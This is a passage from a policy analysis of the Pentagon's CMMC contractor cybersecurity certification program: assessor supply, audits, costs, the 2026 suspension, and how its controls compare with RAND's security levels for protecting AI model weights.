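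The number of qualified people has grown quickly. The table compares the figures that DoD officials gave GAO with those The Cyber AB published eight months later.

| | December 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized C3PAOs | 92 | More than 110 |
| Certified professionals | 1,339 | More than 2,000 |
| Certified assessors | 633 | More than 1,100 |
| Lead assessors, included in the row above | 290 | Not given |

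Until recently, a subsidiary of The Cyber AB trained and certified the assessors. In December 2025, The Cyber AB announced that it was transferring this role to ISACA, a professional certification association. The handover was due to finish on April 1, 2026, and ISACA now runs the exams. The Cyber AB needs a large supply of assessors for the program to succeed, so it is better that another organization decides who passes.

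### How a firm becomes a C3PAO

A firm must meet 12 requirements before it can assess anyone. The Cyber AB handles ten of them. The firm pays an application fee and an activation fee, passes a background check and a foreign ownership review, attends an interview, and proves it has insurance. It signs an agreement and a code of conduct, sets up an appeals process, and shows it has a certified assessor and someone responsible for quality control.

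DoD handles the other two. Its CMMC office runs a separate background check on the people behind the firm, using a contractor whose AI software searches watchlists and news reports. DIBCAC then assesses the firm against the same 110 requirements that the firm will later check at other companies. A candidate that fails even one requirement fails the assessment, whereas a defense contractor with a few minor failures can get conditional status.

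Some candidate C3PAOs do badly. In December 2022, DIBCAC found that one had failed to meet 23 of the 110 requirements and had never done a risk assessment. In early 2024, DIBCAC called off one of four planned assessments because the candidate had misinterpreted the requirements. Others have done well. The Cyber AB says that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, so a small company can meet the standard, although a cybersecurity firm should find it easier than a machine shop.

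The Cyber AB works under a "no-cost" contract and charges fees to the firms it authorizes. This gives it a financial reason to authorize more firms, although a scandal involving a bad one could damage the program it depends on.

### GAO's audit of the plans

From December 2024 to March 2026, GAO audited DoD's preparations for CMMC. It compared DoD's planning documents with seven elements of a sound strategy, such as goals, resources and assigned responsibilities. Two analysts scored each element independently. DoD had fully addressed six elements but only partly addressed the seventh, which concerns outside factors that could prevent the program from meeting its goals.

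GAO identified three such factors after speaking with DoD and industry officials. The private sector might not provide enough assessors. Small companies might leave defense work because of the cost of certification. And the requirements might change, since NIST had already replaced the edition of the standard that CMMC uses. Officials at The Cyber AB and its training subsidiary said they could need up to a year to update courses and exams after DoD finished new rules.

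DoD had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Its officials told GAO that they had not analyzed the outside factors because DoD could not control them, and had not known they needed to document them. GAO pointed out that DoD's own risk guide calls for contingency plans in this situation.

The officials expected to use waivers to manage any problems. Under a January 2025 memo, senior acquisition officials can waive an assessment requirement, but the memo says a waiver would not be appropriate when cleared contractors must do the work. Their subcontractors would still need certificates, even if they could not find an assessor. GAO also warned that frequent waivers could undermine CMMC's long-term viability. A waiver would let DoD award a contract on time, but without verifying the company's security.

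GAO recommended that DoD document the outside factors and develop ways to deal with them, and DoD agreed.

DoD program managers also affect the demand for assessors, because they decide which contracts require a C3PAO assessment. If they require one where a self-assessment would be enough, they lengthen the queue for everyone. DoD introduced an online CMMC course for its acquisition staff in February 2025, and 267 people had completed it by September. The CMMC office hoped that about 113,000 would complete it within a year of the program's start.

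### How long the queue could get

GAO did not say how many companies would need a Level 2 certificate. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (2026), a trade press article about the audit, put the number at about 80,000. Since a certificate lasts three years, C3PAOs would have to complete about 26,700 assessments a year, or about 92 for each of the 290 lead assessors certified by December 2025.

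This probably understates the workload, because every assessment needs at least three certified assessors. The 633 assessors could form 211 teams of three, and each team would have to complete 126 assessments a year, or one every two working days. One of the three mainly reviews quality and could probably serve several teams, so the realistic figure is between 92 and 126 assessments per team. Even the lower figure would be very hard to reach when each assessment covers 320 objectives.

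But the number of companies is uncertain. In the Federal Register, DoD estimated that 8,350 medium and large entities would need a Level 2 certificate. A consultant quoted in ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (2026) used a figure of 100,000 companies of all sizes. The table uses the December 2025 workforce to show how much the choice of number matters.

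| Companies needing a certificate | Assessments a year | Per lead assessor | Per team of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,350 (medium and large only) | 2,783 | 10 | 13 |
| 80,000 | 26,667 | 92 | 126 |
| 100,000 | 33,333 | 115 | 158 |

DoD also forecast that C3PAOs would complete 135 assessments in the first year, 673 in the second, 2,252 in the third and 4,452 in the fourth. The total is only 7,512, so the forecast probably covers only the larger companies. The lead assessors certified by December 2025 could have handled the fourth year's assessments by doing about 15 each. Whether there is a shortage of assessors therefore depends mostly on how many small companies need certificates.

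Some companies at Level 2 may assess themselves, which would reduce the total, but the law firm McDermott Will & Emery concluded from DoD's proposed rule that C3PAOs would handle a significant majority of Level 2 requirements. Demand could also be higher than the three-year cycle implies, since a company that makes a significant change to a certified network has to pay for another complete assessment, according to The Cyber AB.

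The number of assessors has grown since December, which has helped. With 1,100 assessors, each team of three would need to complete about 73 assessments a year to cover 80,000 companies. The Cyber AB expected the program to have enough C3PAOs and assessors by the end of 2028, although it has an interest in saying so.

The Cyber AB has also proposed reducing the minimum team size from three assessors to two. A lead assessor could then examine a small company alone, with another assessor reviewing the quality of the work. With the December 2025 workforce, this would raise the maximum number of teams from 211 to 290, where the supply of lead assessors would run out. However, a small company's result would depend more heavily on one person's judgement of the evidence.

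### Why assessors had too little work

In February 2026, C3PAOs issued 125 Level 2 certificates, about 8 percent of the 1,496 they had capacity for, according to ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck Coming* (2026). Their average use of capacity had been below 10 percent since the program began. ISI Defense advises contractors on compliance and used these figures to urge them to start early.

ISI Defense took its data from a Cyber AB meeting but did not explain how it calculated capacity. Its figure implies more than five assessments a month for each of the 290 leads, which seems fast. If each lead could manage only two, capacity would be 580 a month, and the 125 certificates would be 22 percent of that. Assessors may therefore have used well over 8 percent of their capacity, but they would still have had a lot of spare time.

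Some C3PAOs were nonetheless busy. In spring 2026, Redspin, one of the first C3PAOs, told ExecutiveGov that its next available slot was around November, though earlier ones often opened up. Its chief information security officer, Thomas Graham, disagreed that waits were long, saying that booking six to ten months ahead was not unusual and that companies could use the time to prepare. Redspin sells assessments, so it has a reason to play down waits, but the head of a consultancy that is not a C3PAO agreed with him.

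The work may be unevenly spread among C3PAOs. Redspin said it had completed over 1,000 assessments, while The Cyber AB counted about 2,000 certificates from all C3PAOs between early 2025 and August 2026. Redspin's count may include other kinds of assessment, but a few well-known firms could be fully booked while many others look for customers.

Assessors can be idle even when a shortage is forecast, because demand changes over time and assessors cannot save unused appointments for later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C3PAOs can complete 600 assessments a month but only 125 companies are ready each month, which leaves 475 appointments unused. A year later, a contract deadline approaches and 1,500 companies apply each month. The queue then grows by 900 a month and reaches 10,800 companies after another year. A company that joins at that point waits 18 months. If companies had used all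 the spare appointments in the first year, the wait would be less than nine months.

ISI Defense blames the low use on contractors who are not ready, which is plausible because even some firms that wanted to become C3PAOs had misunderstood the requirements. Companies also had little reason to hurry before Phase 2, because few contracts required a certificate and a certificate's three years start when the company gets it. DoD offers free help with preparation, though signing up does not show that a company has fixed its network. GAO reported that 21,535 companies were taking part in Project Spectrum, DoD's cybersecurity training program for smaller firms, in July 2025. About 1,600 were using the National Security Agency's free services, which can help with some of the requirements.

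Two commentators told ExecutiveGov that CMMC needed thousands of C3PAOs to lower fees and shorten waits. More competition might reduce fees, but extra assessors would not produce many more certificates until more companies were ready to pass.

Idle time can reduce the future supply of assessors. ISI Defense says C3PAOs have turned to advising companies and running mock assessments, which leaves less time for real ones. When DoD suspended Phase 2 in July 2026, it removed the deadline that many firms had invested to meet. The following month, the Cyber AB told DoD that the assessors could not survive another long pause while DoD rewrote its rules. If a government wants private assessors to be ready before companies need them, it has to keep to its schedule or pay them to wait.

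### Who pays the assessor

A company that needs a certificate chooses its C3PAO and pays for the assessment. The C3PAO would like the company to hire it again in three years and recommend it to others. When many assessors are short of work, each customer matters more. This can affect the result even if the assessor is honest, because many requirements involve judgement and it is easy to accept borderline evidence from a client. The pressure could be worse for an assessor of frontier labs, because it would have only a handful of possible clients.

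The CMMC rule deals most directly with assessors who also give advice, requiring anyone who has advised a company on CMMC to wait three years before assessing it. If Tamarack Sensors, the invented camera maker, pays a firm to help write its security plan, the firm cannot assess Tamarack the next year, because it would be judging its own work. The restriction also makes idle time more expensive for a C3PAO, because if it fills empty months with consulting, it loses those clients as assessment customers.

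The rule also sets a one-year cooling-off period for The Cyber AB. Such periods are meant to stop people from moving straight from an oversight body to the industry it oversees. Under the code of conduct, C3PAOs must avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest, and The Cyber AB can end the authorization of a firm that breaks it. Before a C3PAO sends its report to DoD, a certified assessor who did not work on that assessment must review it. The review should catch careless mistakes, but the reviewer works for the same C3PAO and has the same interest in keeping the client.

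Tamarack could appeal a bad result through the C3PAO's own process and then take the dispute to The Cyber AB. Appeals protect companies from assessors who are too harsh, but they don't expose lenient assessors, because a company that passes when it should have failed has no reason to appeal. DoD has to find those cases itself, which it can do by sending DIBCAC to reassess a certified company.

Even with these problems, a paid outsider may be more candid than the company's own staff. The Cyber AB, which also had to meet the 110 requirements, admitted that its self-assessment was less rigorous than the mock assessment and DIBCAC assessment that followed. It said internal IT staff have a conflict of interest because their managers may treat any problem they report as a failure of the staff's own work. The Cyber AB exists to promote outside assessment, but this admission is unflattering to it.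 Its experience also only shows that an assessment by DIBCAC's government assessors was more rigorous than a self-assessment. Unlike DIBCAC, C3PAOs have a financial tie to the company they assess.

### The audit of C3PAO authorization

In January 2025, DoD OIG reported that DoD had not ensured that The Cyber AB authorized only qualified C3PAOs. Its auditors had reviewed the files of 11 of the 48 C3PAOs authorized by September 2023 and observed DIBCAC assess three candidates.

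The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct for two of the 11 firms. Its chief executive said the documents might have been lost when the organization moved to a new computer system in 2022. The auditors said that without them, The Cyber AB could not enforce the terms by ending a firm's authorization.

At four firms, the person in charge of quality control lacked the required certification. The Cyber AB had not strictly enforced this requirement because it did not think the job needed technical skills. DoD's CMMC office said it had told The Cyber AB about the requirement but had never put it in writing. The 2024 CMMC rule now requires a certified assessor to do the quality control.

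The Cyber AB had also failed to check properly that all 11 firms had the staff they claimed. When a firm said its assessor or quality lead was an employee, The Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and checked that it matched the firm's usual format. A former employee could still have a working address, and an address does not show a person's job.

The auditors largely agreed with DIBCAC's work but disputed two of its decisions. The standard requires a company to disable accounts that nobody has used for a defined period. One candidate had not defined a period, but DIBCAC passed it because the candidate had only two employees. DIBCAC's parent agency later accepted that this was wrong. The other candidate had a rule for individual accounts but none for shared group accounts. The agency defended passing this candidate, saying that its cloud system did not allow group accounts,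 but gave the auditors no documents to prove this. The auditors said both candidates should have failed. Even experienced government assessors can disagree about whether a company meets a fairly simple requirement.

These faults mostly concern paperwork and staffing. Neither the auditors nor GAO examined whether C3PAOs reach accurate conclusions about contractors. DIBCAC could randomly recheck the roughly 2,000 certified companies, just as it could recheck self-assessments to see how inflated they are. Without such rechecks, DoD cannot tell whether a C3PAO passes most of its clients because they are well prepared or because it is lenient.

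The auditors blamed the authorization faults on DoD's lack of a process for checking The Cyber AB's decisions. DoD replied that it relied on ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditation bodies that requires a peer review. The Cyber AB was originally supposed to comply by April 2023, but DoD changed the contract to give it until at least December 2026, and it could keep authorizing C3PAOs in the meantime. The auditors also noted that the standard would not cover mistakes by DIBCAC or DoD's own CMMC office.

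C3PAOs must pass a new DIBCAC assessment every three years, but the auditors found that DoD had no formal process for rechecking the other requirements. Between those assessments, a firm could come under foreign ownership or lose its certified staff. DoD said that renewal followed the same process as the first authorization and promised to put more detail in The Cyber AB's contract. It also told the auditors that every existing C3PAO would need reauthorization before it could begin assessments under the revised program.

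DoD OIG (2025) still lists eight recommendations from the audit as open, including creating a quality assurance process for authorizations and checking employment records instead of email addresses.

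## What certification costs and why the Pentagon suspended it

DoD suspended mandatory outside certification mainly because officials believed it cost small companies too much. By then, DoD had estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first Level 2 assessment by a C3PAO, while the Small Business Administration (SBA) had put the cost at $593,800.

### Two estimates

CSIS divides the cost of certification into the assessor's fee, the time a company spends preparing evidence and taking part in the assessment, and the work of fixing any weaknesses that would make it fail.

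DoD's estimate includes the first two costs: about $31,000 for the fee and about $71,000 for preparation, documentation, the company's time during the assessment, and the senior official's affirmation. In a paperwork filing, DoD estimated that a Level 2 certification takes an average of about 526 hours, or 13 weeks of full-time work for one person.

DoD left out the third cost because it assumed that companies with CUI already met the 110 requirements in their contracts. For a company that doesn't, meeting them can cost more than the assessment. The company may need encryption, new log-in tools and a separate network for CUI, and must then keep paying for licenses, cloud hosting, monitoring and security staff. CSIS says total costs can reach the SBA figure, so most of the $491,800 difference between the two estimates is probably the cost of meeting the requirements rather than proving compliance.

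The SBA also estimated that a small company eligible for self-assessment would spend about $388,600, according to MeriTalk. That is 65 percent of the third-party figure, and the suspension does not remove that cost. The $205,200 difference may overstate the added cost of outside assessment, because companies with more sensitive CUI are more likely to need a C3PAO and may have more complicated networks to secure.

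| Cost | Included in DoD's $102,000? | Does the company still pay it during the suspension? |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor's fee | Yes, about $31,000 | Only if it chooses to, or a prime contractor insists |
| Preparing evidence and taking part in the assessment | Yes, about $71,000 | In part, since a self-assessment also needs a security plan and evidence |
| Fixing weaknesses and running the security measures | No | Yes, if it has CUI |

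This makes the SBA figure awkward evidence for the suspension. A company that would have to spend several hundred thousand dollars to pass is not meeting requirements that its contract still imposes. The suspension saves an honest company the fee and some of the paperwork, but it saves a company much more if it puts off the repairs and falsely reports a passing score.

DoD's estimate is less fair to newcomers. A machine shop that has never had a defense contract didn't already have to meet the 110 requirements, so for that shop the whole amount is a cost of entering the market.

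Individual quotes can fall between the two estimates. MeriTalk reported that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company called SmartCert, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that the company had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor and any necessary fixes. That is a third of the SBA's figure, but nearly $40,000 per employee.

### Who pays

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable expenses. The contractor may be able to charge some of its security spending directly to the contract or spread it over several contracts as overhead, but it has to document the spending, and the government can refuse to pay. Under a fixed-price contract, the contractor gets the agreed price whatever it spends, so it has to include the expected cost of certification in its bid. While DoD was writing the CMMC rule, industry commenters asked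 it to state that reassessment and recertification costs were reimbursable, but CSIS notes that DoD declined.

Small companies find it harder to recover the cost of certification through their prices. Suppose Tamarack Sensors, the invented camera maker, spends $102,000 on a certificate that lasts three years, or $34,000 a year. If it sells $2 million worth of equipment to DoD each year, it has to raise its prices by 1.7 percent to cover the certificate. A competitor with sales of $200 million would have to raise its prices by less than 0.1 percent, even if its certificate cost five times as much.

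A company seeking its first defense contract has to pay for certification before it can compete, and it may then lose. More companies are likely to face this risk now that fixed-price contracts are the default. An executive order set that policy across the executive branch on April 30, 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Memo Signals Major Push Toward Commercial Accounting, Fixed Pricing*.

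Many small companies also face these costs without holding any CUI. CSIS reports that prime contractors have increasingly required Level 2 from such subcontractors in case they need to share CUI with them later. This reduces the primes' risk, but the subcontractors pay most of the cost.

### The suspension

Small companies had been pressing DoD about CMMC for months. DoD's small-business office surveyed them about their readiness for it in October 2025, shortly before Phase 1 began, according to NSBA's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Small Business Defense Contractors* (2026). NSBA is a small-business lobby group and was in contact with DoD before the suspension.

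On July 13, 2026, Kirsten Davies, DoD's chief information officer, and Michael Duffey, its under secretary for acquisition, announced that DoD was suspending Phase 2 immediately, along with the later phases. The order also required contracting officers to remove C3PAO requirements from solicitations already open.

Davies blamed high compliance costs, "severe shortages" of assessors and complex regulatory timelines, which she said were driving small companies and newcomers away from DoD contracts. MeriTalk's *DOD CMMC Task Force Seeks Industry Input on Cybersecurity Reforms* includes her full statement. She also cited the SBA's reports as evidence, according to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*. The assessor shortage was still a forecast, because many assessors had too little work in early 2026. But once Phase 2 began, DoD might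 have had to issue many waivers to keep its purchases on schedule, and GAO had already warned against relying on them.

Some companies had just paid for certificates to meet the November deadline. Davies told reporters that this money was not "spent in vain", because spending on security contributes to national security, DefenseScoop reported. That is a fair point about the money spent on fixing security problems, but less so about the certification fee, since a company that bought a certificate early to get ahead of its competitors had lost much of that advantage.

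DoD gave a new CMMC Reform Task Force 60 days to review the program. The task force first met on July 16, with members from the SBA, the White House, and DoD's offices for acquisition, intelligence, information technology, legal affairs, public affairs and relations with Congress. Davies would not name the members but promised to publish their report, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026).

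The task force asked industry for comments by August 14 and received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages. DoD's meetings around the country drew more than 3,000 people. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes Davies as saying that more than half of the respondents favored a pause and "some level of reform".

This is weaker support than it sounds, because the respondents chose to take part, and a company that wants a few changes to the paperwork would count the same as one that wants to abolish outside assessment. DoD had also said it would use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" (quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy), so contractors content with the program had less reason to respond.

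DoD made the suspension binding on its contracting officers on September 3, before the 60-day review period ended on September 11. John Tenaglia, who heads DoD's contracting policy office, issued a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts without first rewriting those regulations. The deviation required contracting officers to remove third-party assessment requirements from existing contracts as well as open solicitations.

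### What stayed in force

Contractors must still protect CUI, meet the 110 requirements, report cyber incidents, assess themselves, and have a senior official affirm the result every year. DoD says on its CMMC page that it will also carry out "select government-led assessments".

According to the same page, the program may for now require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2. This also stops Level 3 certification, although DoD's own assessors conduct it and few small companies need it. The law firm Troutman (2026) told clients to expect DoD to remove Level 2 and Level 3 certification requirements from their contracts.

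The Justice Department has kept enforcing the underlying duties. It announced its $13 million settlement with the two ILC companies in November, almost four months into the suspension.

Prime contractors can also keep asking for certificates. In a summer 2026 Redspin survey, only 23.3 percent of prime contractors said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, and another 39.5 percent had not decided. Among subcontractors, 76.6 percent had heard nothing from their prime about the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2 percent of respondents were either continuing toward certification or already certified. Redspin sells assessments, and that figure combines companies still spending money with companies that had already finished. About a fifth of respondents said they were delaying certification or significantly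 slowing their work on it.

### What the review found

In late October, Federal News Network published the first detailed accounts of the responses, in two articles covering internal DoD summaries and options from the task force. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, describes both articles. Of the 997 responses summarized, 509 came from the defense industrial base, so Davies's majority may not have been a majority of contractors.

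Respondents often complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some objected to the assessors' fees. A company that assesses itself honestly avoids those fees but has most of the other problems.

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) divides the task force's ideas into short- and medium-term steps. The simpler ones are to mark CUI better, give assessors more consistent guidance, and explain more clearly which systems need protection. Steps that would take longer include giving companies credit for work done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing some weaknesses, and moving to Revision 3 of the NIST standard. The task force also discussed restarting Phase 2 in a narrower form. DoD had not approved any of these options when Hive Systems described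 them on October 30.

Phase 2 was still suspended on November 18, when the House Small Business Subcommittee on Contracting and Infrastructure held its hearing. The program remains in Phase 1, with no announced date for starting Phase 2. Congress seems to expect some version of the program to survive. On November 11, the House passed a bill that would have the SBA help small companies comply with CMMC or, as MeriTalk's *House Passes Small Business Cybersecurity, Foreign Threats Bills* paraphrases it, "a successor program". The bill still needed the Senate's approval.

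### Over-marked information

Contractors and officials agree most on the need for clearer CUI marking, because over-marking makes suppliers secure information that isn't sensitive. Lattie told the subcommittee that his company and the task force had both concluded that clearer marking could do more than any other change to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He opposed weakening the requirements because "the threat is real."

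Davies's office has acknowledged that DoD's marking is inconsistent. In a LinkedIn post that Harper describes, the office listed industry recommendations, including standard guidance on common types of data and mandatory "portion marking", in which officials mark each sensitive part of a document separately. At the hearing, Allison Giddens of the manufacturer Win-Tech asked that subcontractors be able to ask the government directly about marking and get an answer by a set deadline.

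Better marking costs contractors nothing and still protects the information that needs it. But DoD's program offices have to do the work, and their officials have a reason to over-mark, since they may be blamed if under-marked information leaks, while suppliers pay for any unnecessary protection. Unless someone reviews the markings or penalizes over-marking, instructions to mark carefully may not change much.

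Two witnesses also proposed secure online workspaces, where a supplier could view and use sensitive files without building a network to store them. MeriTalk reports that Giddens cautioned that machine shops would still need some printed drawings on the shop floor.

### The argument over outside assessment

Davies's main criticism of CMMC is that "compliance doesn't equal security". She wants to replace point-in-time assessments with something continuous that keeps pace with the threat. The criticism is fair, but during the suspension DoD is relying on self-assessments, which are also point-in-time and which DoD rarely checks. Her argument supports adding continuous monitoring or penetration tests to the outside assessment, but gives little reason to drop that assessment before a replacement exists.

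By her own account, assessors asked her how anyone would now prove that contractors follow federal policy, and she said that DoD still had to resolve that question. In its response to the task force, the Cyber AB called CMMC's private, market-based approach "the converse of bureaucracy", but it also supported reducing duplicated documentation and interpreting the requirements more consistently. Its income depends on the program, so its defense of the model is less informative than its admission that assessors interpret the requirements inconsistently.

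Redspin's *Reforming CMMC RFI* (2026) accepts that companies face high compliance costs, administrative burdens and "assessment bottlenecks". This concession deserves some weight because Redspin would gain from more assessments, but the company also sells help with preparation and could do well under a revised program.

Other vendors blame the contractors. Magna5's *The CMMC Pause is Not a Pass* (2026) argues that the main obstacle has been companies' lack of readiness rather than the fee, and that many C3PAOs had open appointments for months. Magna5 has an interest in this claim because it sells help with getting ready, but the claim fits the low use of assessors' capacity and the weaknesses that the inspector general found.

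*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to DoD's compliance experts. These changes would reduce the cost of complying as well as the cost of the assessment, but flexible requirements are harder to assess consistently.

CSIS proposes keeping the checks and helping small companies pay for them. It suggests ten-year SBA loans, which companies could repay through their contract rates or have forgiven if they met performance targets. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already run grant programs that can pay for CMMC compliance. CSIS also wants DoD to discourage prime contractors from demanding Level 2 where Level 1 would be enough. These proposals directly address the complaint about cost, although taxpayers would bear some of that cost.

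DoD remains open to private certification in other areas. A DoD memo of September 14, 2026, described by Holland & Knight, directs the department to accept independent accounting firms' certifications of contractors' business systems in place of its own reviews. Contractors already undergo those reviews, whereas a C3PAO's certificate was a new burden for most companies because nobody had checked them before.

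### Why certification was easy to suspend

Thousands of small companies bore the costs of CMMC. They could put a dollar figure on those costs, and they had the SBA and members of Congress to speak for them. The benefits were spread across the whole country and were mostly invisible, because prevented thefts go unnoticed. DoD had no measure of the benefits to compare with the $593,800 cost, and it had not rechecked a random sample of certified companies.

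DoD also created more opponents of the program than it had to. Careless marking of information and cautious prime contractors brought in companies with little or nothing sensitive to protect, and these companies had the best grounds for complaint.

The requirement was also easy to remove. DoD announced the first version of CMMC in 2019 but did not get the program into contracts until November 2025. Officials ordered third-party requirements out of existing contracts just 52 days after announcing the suspension. Companies that had hired staff or trained as assessors had relied on a schedule that DoD could change by memo. In MeriTalk's *CMMC Pause Divides Cyber Experts on Compliance Future*, Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio said that many contractors had made budget, staffing and technology decisions expecting the requirements to go ahead.

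Frontier labs would find it harder to argue that they cannot afford an assessment. But there are so few labs that each could lobby the government on its own, and a prevented theft of model weights would be just as hard for the public to see. A program for labs would be easier to defend if the government measured from the start how often its assessors found serious weaknesses the labs had missed.

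## Whether these controls would protect model weights

DoD wrote its rules for contractors mainly to protect documents and drawings. The most detailed public account of how to protect model weights is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by RAND, an American research organization. RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and set out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should stop.

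### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Independent layers of defense | Standard for government information that RAND includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Not specified | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Not specified | None |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | 2 | SP 800-171 and CMMC Level 3 |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | 4 | FedRAMP High, for cloud services |
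| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | 8 | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented information |

An independent layer should still work after every other layer has failed. RAND recommends more layers at the higher levels because a state may know of software flaws that nobody else has found. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

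SP 800-171 is one of about 40 measures that RAND adds at SL3, so a company that meets the standard can still be far from that level. RAND also included only the standard's security requirements, without any assessment process. It was less optimistic than DoD about CMMC Level 3, which was unfinished in 2024. DoD aims Level 3 at "advanced persistent threats", which include state hackers, while RAND expected it to be useful against persistent attackers who don't work for a state.

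The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The lists of measures for the top two levels are therefore informed guesses, and RAND presents all five lists as a guide rather than a complete standard.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Nevo, the report's first author, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5 (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force is drafting a standard. Its participants include AI lab executives, data center operators and chip makers (Institute for Security and Technology, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*). The group's first draft, published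 in March 2026, plans for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026).

### Five controls compared

RAND matches whole standards to its levels but does not grade individual controls. The grades below are inferences from its descriptions of the levels, except the one marked with an asterisk, which follows RAND's own matching. Each grade is the highest level whose main requirements the rules roughly cover.

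| Control | SP 800-171 | SP 800-171 plus the 24 CMMC Level 3 additions | Rules for Top Secret compartmented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider access | SL2 | SL2 | SL4 for vetting, SL2 for copying |
| Network isolation | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
| Hardware supply chain | No specific requirement | SL3 | SL3 |
| Physical protection | SL2 | SL2 | SL5* |
| Detection | SL2 | SL3 | SL3 |

Insider access is the most worrying gap. SP 800-171 requires a company to screen people before they see CUI and to give them only the access their jobs need. SP 800-172 also includes a rule requiring two people to approve a sensitive action, but DoD did not choose it for CMMC Level 3. RAND's experts thought bribery or persuasion had a 60 to 80 percent chance of helping a capable criminal group steal weights from a company with basic security, and a more than 80 percent chance of helping a leading state do so.

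A government clearance involves much deeper vetting, using records that private employers cannot see. But a cleared employee who needs a file can usually read all of it. At SL3, even authorized researchers would have to work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult. A lab could therefore have every researcher cleared and still fall short of SL3.

Labs can only partly imitate the government's vetting of staff. The SL5 draft has five grades of staff, a disclosure form modeled on the government's own, and interviews for the two highest grades. Thiergart and colleagues concede that these measures may not be enough against a leading state and that labs may need government involvement.

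The classified rules are a better model for network isolation than CMMC, because the government keeps its classified networks separate from the internet. SP 800-171 requires a company to control traffic at the edge of its network, and CMMC Level 3 adds physical or logical isolation, which can be done with software settings. The SL5 draft would disconnect a lab's most sensitive network from all outside networks and keep the weights in even more isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. The network could link several sites through two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers. The government has stronger encryption devices, but a lab would need its cooperation to get them.

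Neither contractor system can do much about the hardware supply chain, because requiring companies to use secure chips doesn't help if nobody makes them. The edition of SP 800-171 that CMMC uses has no section on supply chains, though CMMC Level 3 requires companies to assess their supply chain risks and plan for them. At SL4, RAND would have experts audit the firmware of all hardware, and it identified network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap. The SL5 draft adds X-ray inspection of critical parts and tests on a sample of each lab's AI chips.

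Of the classified rules, those on physical protection transfer most directly to model weights. SP 800-171 requires locks, escorts and visitor logs, whereas the government keeps compartmented intelligence in rooms with unbroken walls, soundproofing and alarms that guards must answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. Both RAND and the SL5 draft build on the specifications for these rooms, although the draft says data centers may need a revised version. The draft also requires guarded or alarmed cabling for all traffic that leaves a weight enclave, while the government requires it only for unencrypted traffic that leaves an intelligence room.

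Neither document requires a government inspector. RAND doesn't think a lab needs government accreditation to reach SL5, and the SL5 draft has the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its facilities. This would reintroduce the weakness of self-assessment at the security level where a mistake would matter most.

CMMC Level 3's detection requirements are fairly close to those of RAND's SL3. Both involve watching continuously for intruders and looking for signs of a break-in that the company may have missed. SL4 is much stricter, requiring the lab to store its logs on hardware that prevents anyone from changing them and to investigate any communication that doesn't match a known, legitimate pattern. DCSA's pooled reports of suspicious contacts would add information that a lab could not gather alone.

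### What the contractor rules leave out

SP 800-171 covers information in storage and in transit, but weights are also vulnerable while a model is running. A lab may spread copies over thousands of AI chips, which have to work with decrypted weights. At SL4, RAND calls for confidential computing, in which the chip keeps data in a protected area that the rest of the computer cannot read. In 2024, the versions available for graphics processors did not protect against physical attacks on the chip.

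Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial accelerators still fell short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on the host computer's main processor for part of their isolation, and manufacturers still did not claim that their chips would stop physical attacks. A lab that wants better chips has to persuade a manufacturer years in advance, before the design is final.

A contractor can refuse outsiders any access to a system that holds CUI, but a lab sells the public access to its models. Customers can train an imitation of a model on its responses, or try to work out some of its weights from them. SP 800-171's access rules do little to prevent this, because the attacker may be a paying customer with a valid account. The defenses RAND lists include limiting the number of queries and looking for suspicious patterns across many accounts, though RAND considers its AI-specific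 defenses less reliable than most of its other measures.

RAND also treats the size of the weights as a defense. If data can leave the machines that store them only very slowly, a thief needs a very long time to steal a full copy, even if nobody notices. RAND gives the example of a server that releases at most 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, copying one terabyte of weights would take about 285 years. RAND advises labs to assume that a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size could still be useful, which reduces the time to about 29 years.

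The protection depends heavily on the exact limits. RAND also suggests that each approved researcher could get one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. An attacker who controlled all 50 could remove a 100-gigabyte copy of the weights in two months. Controlling so many accounts would be difficult, but this monthly limit is much weaker than the hourly one.

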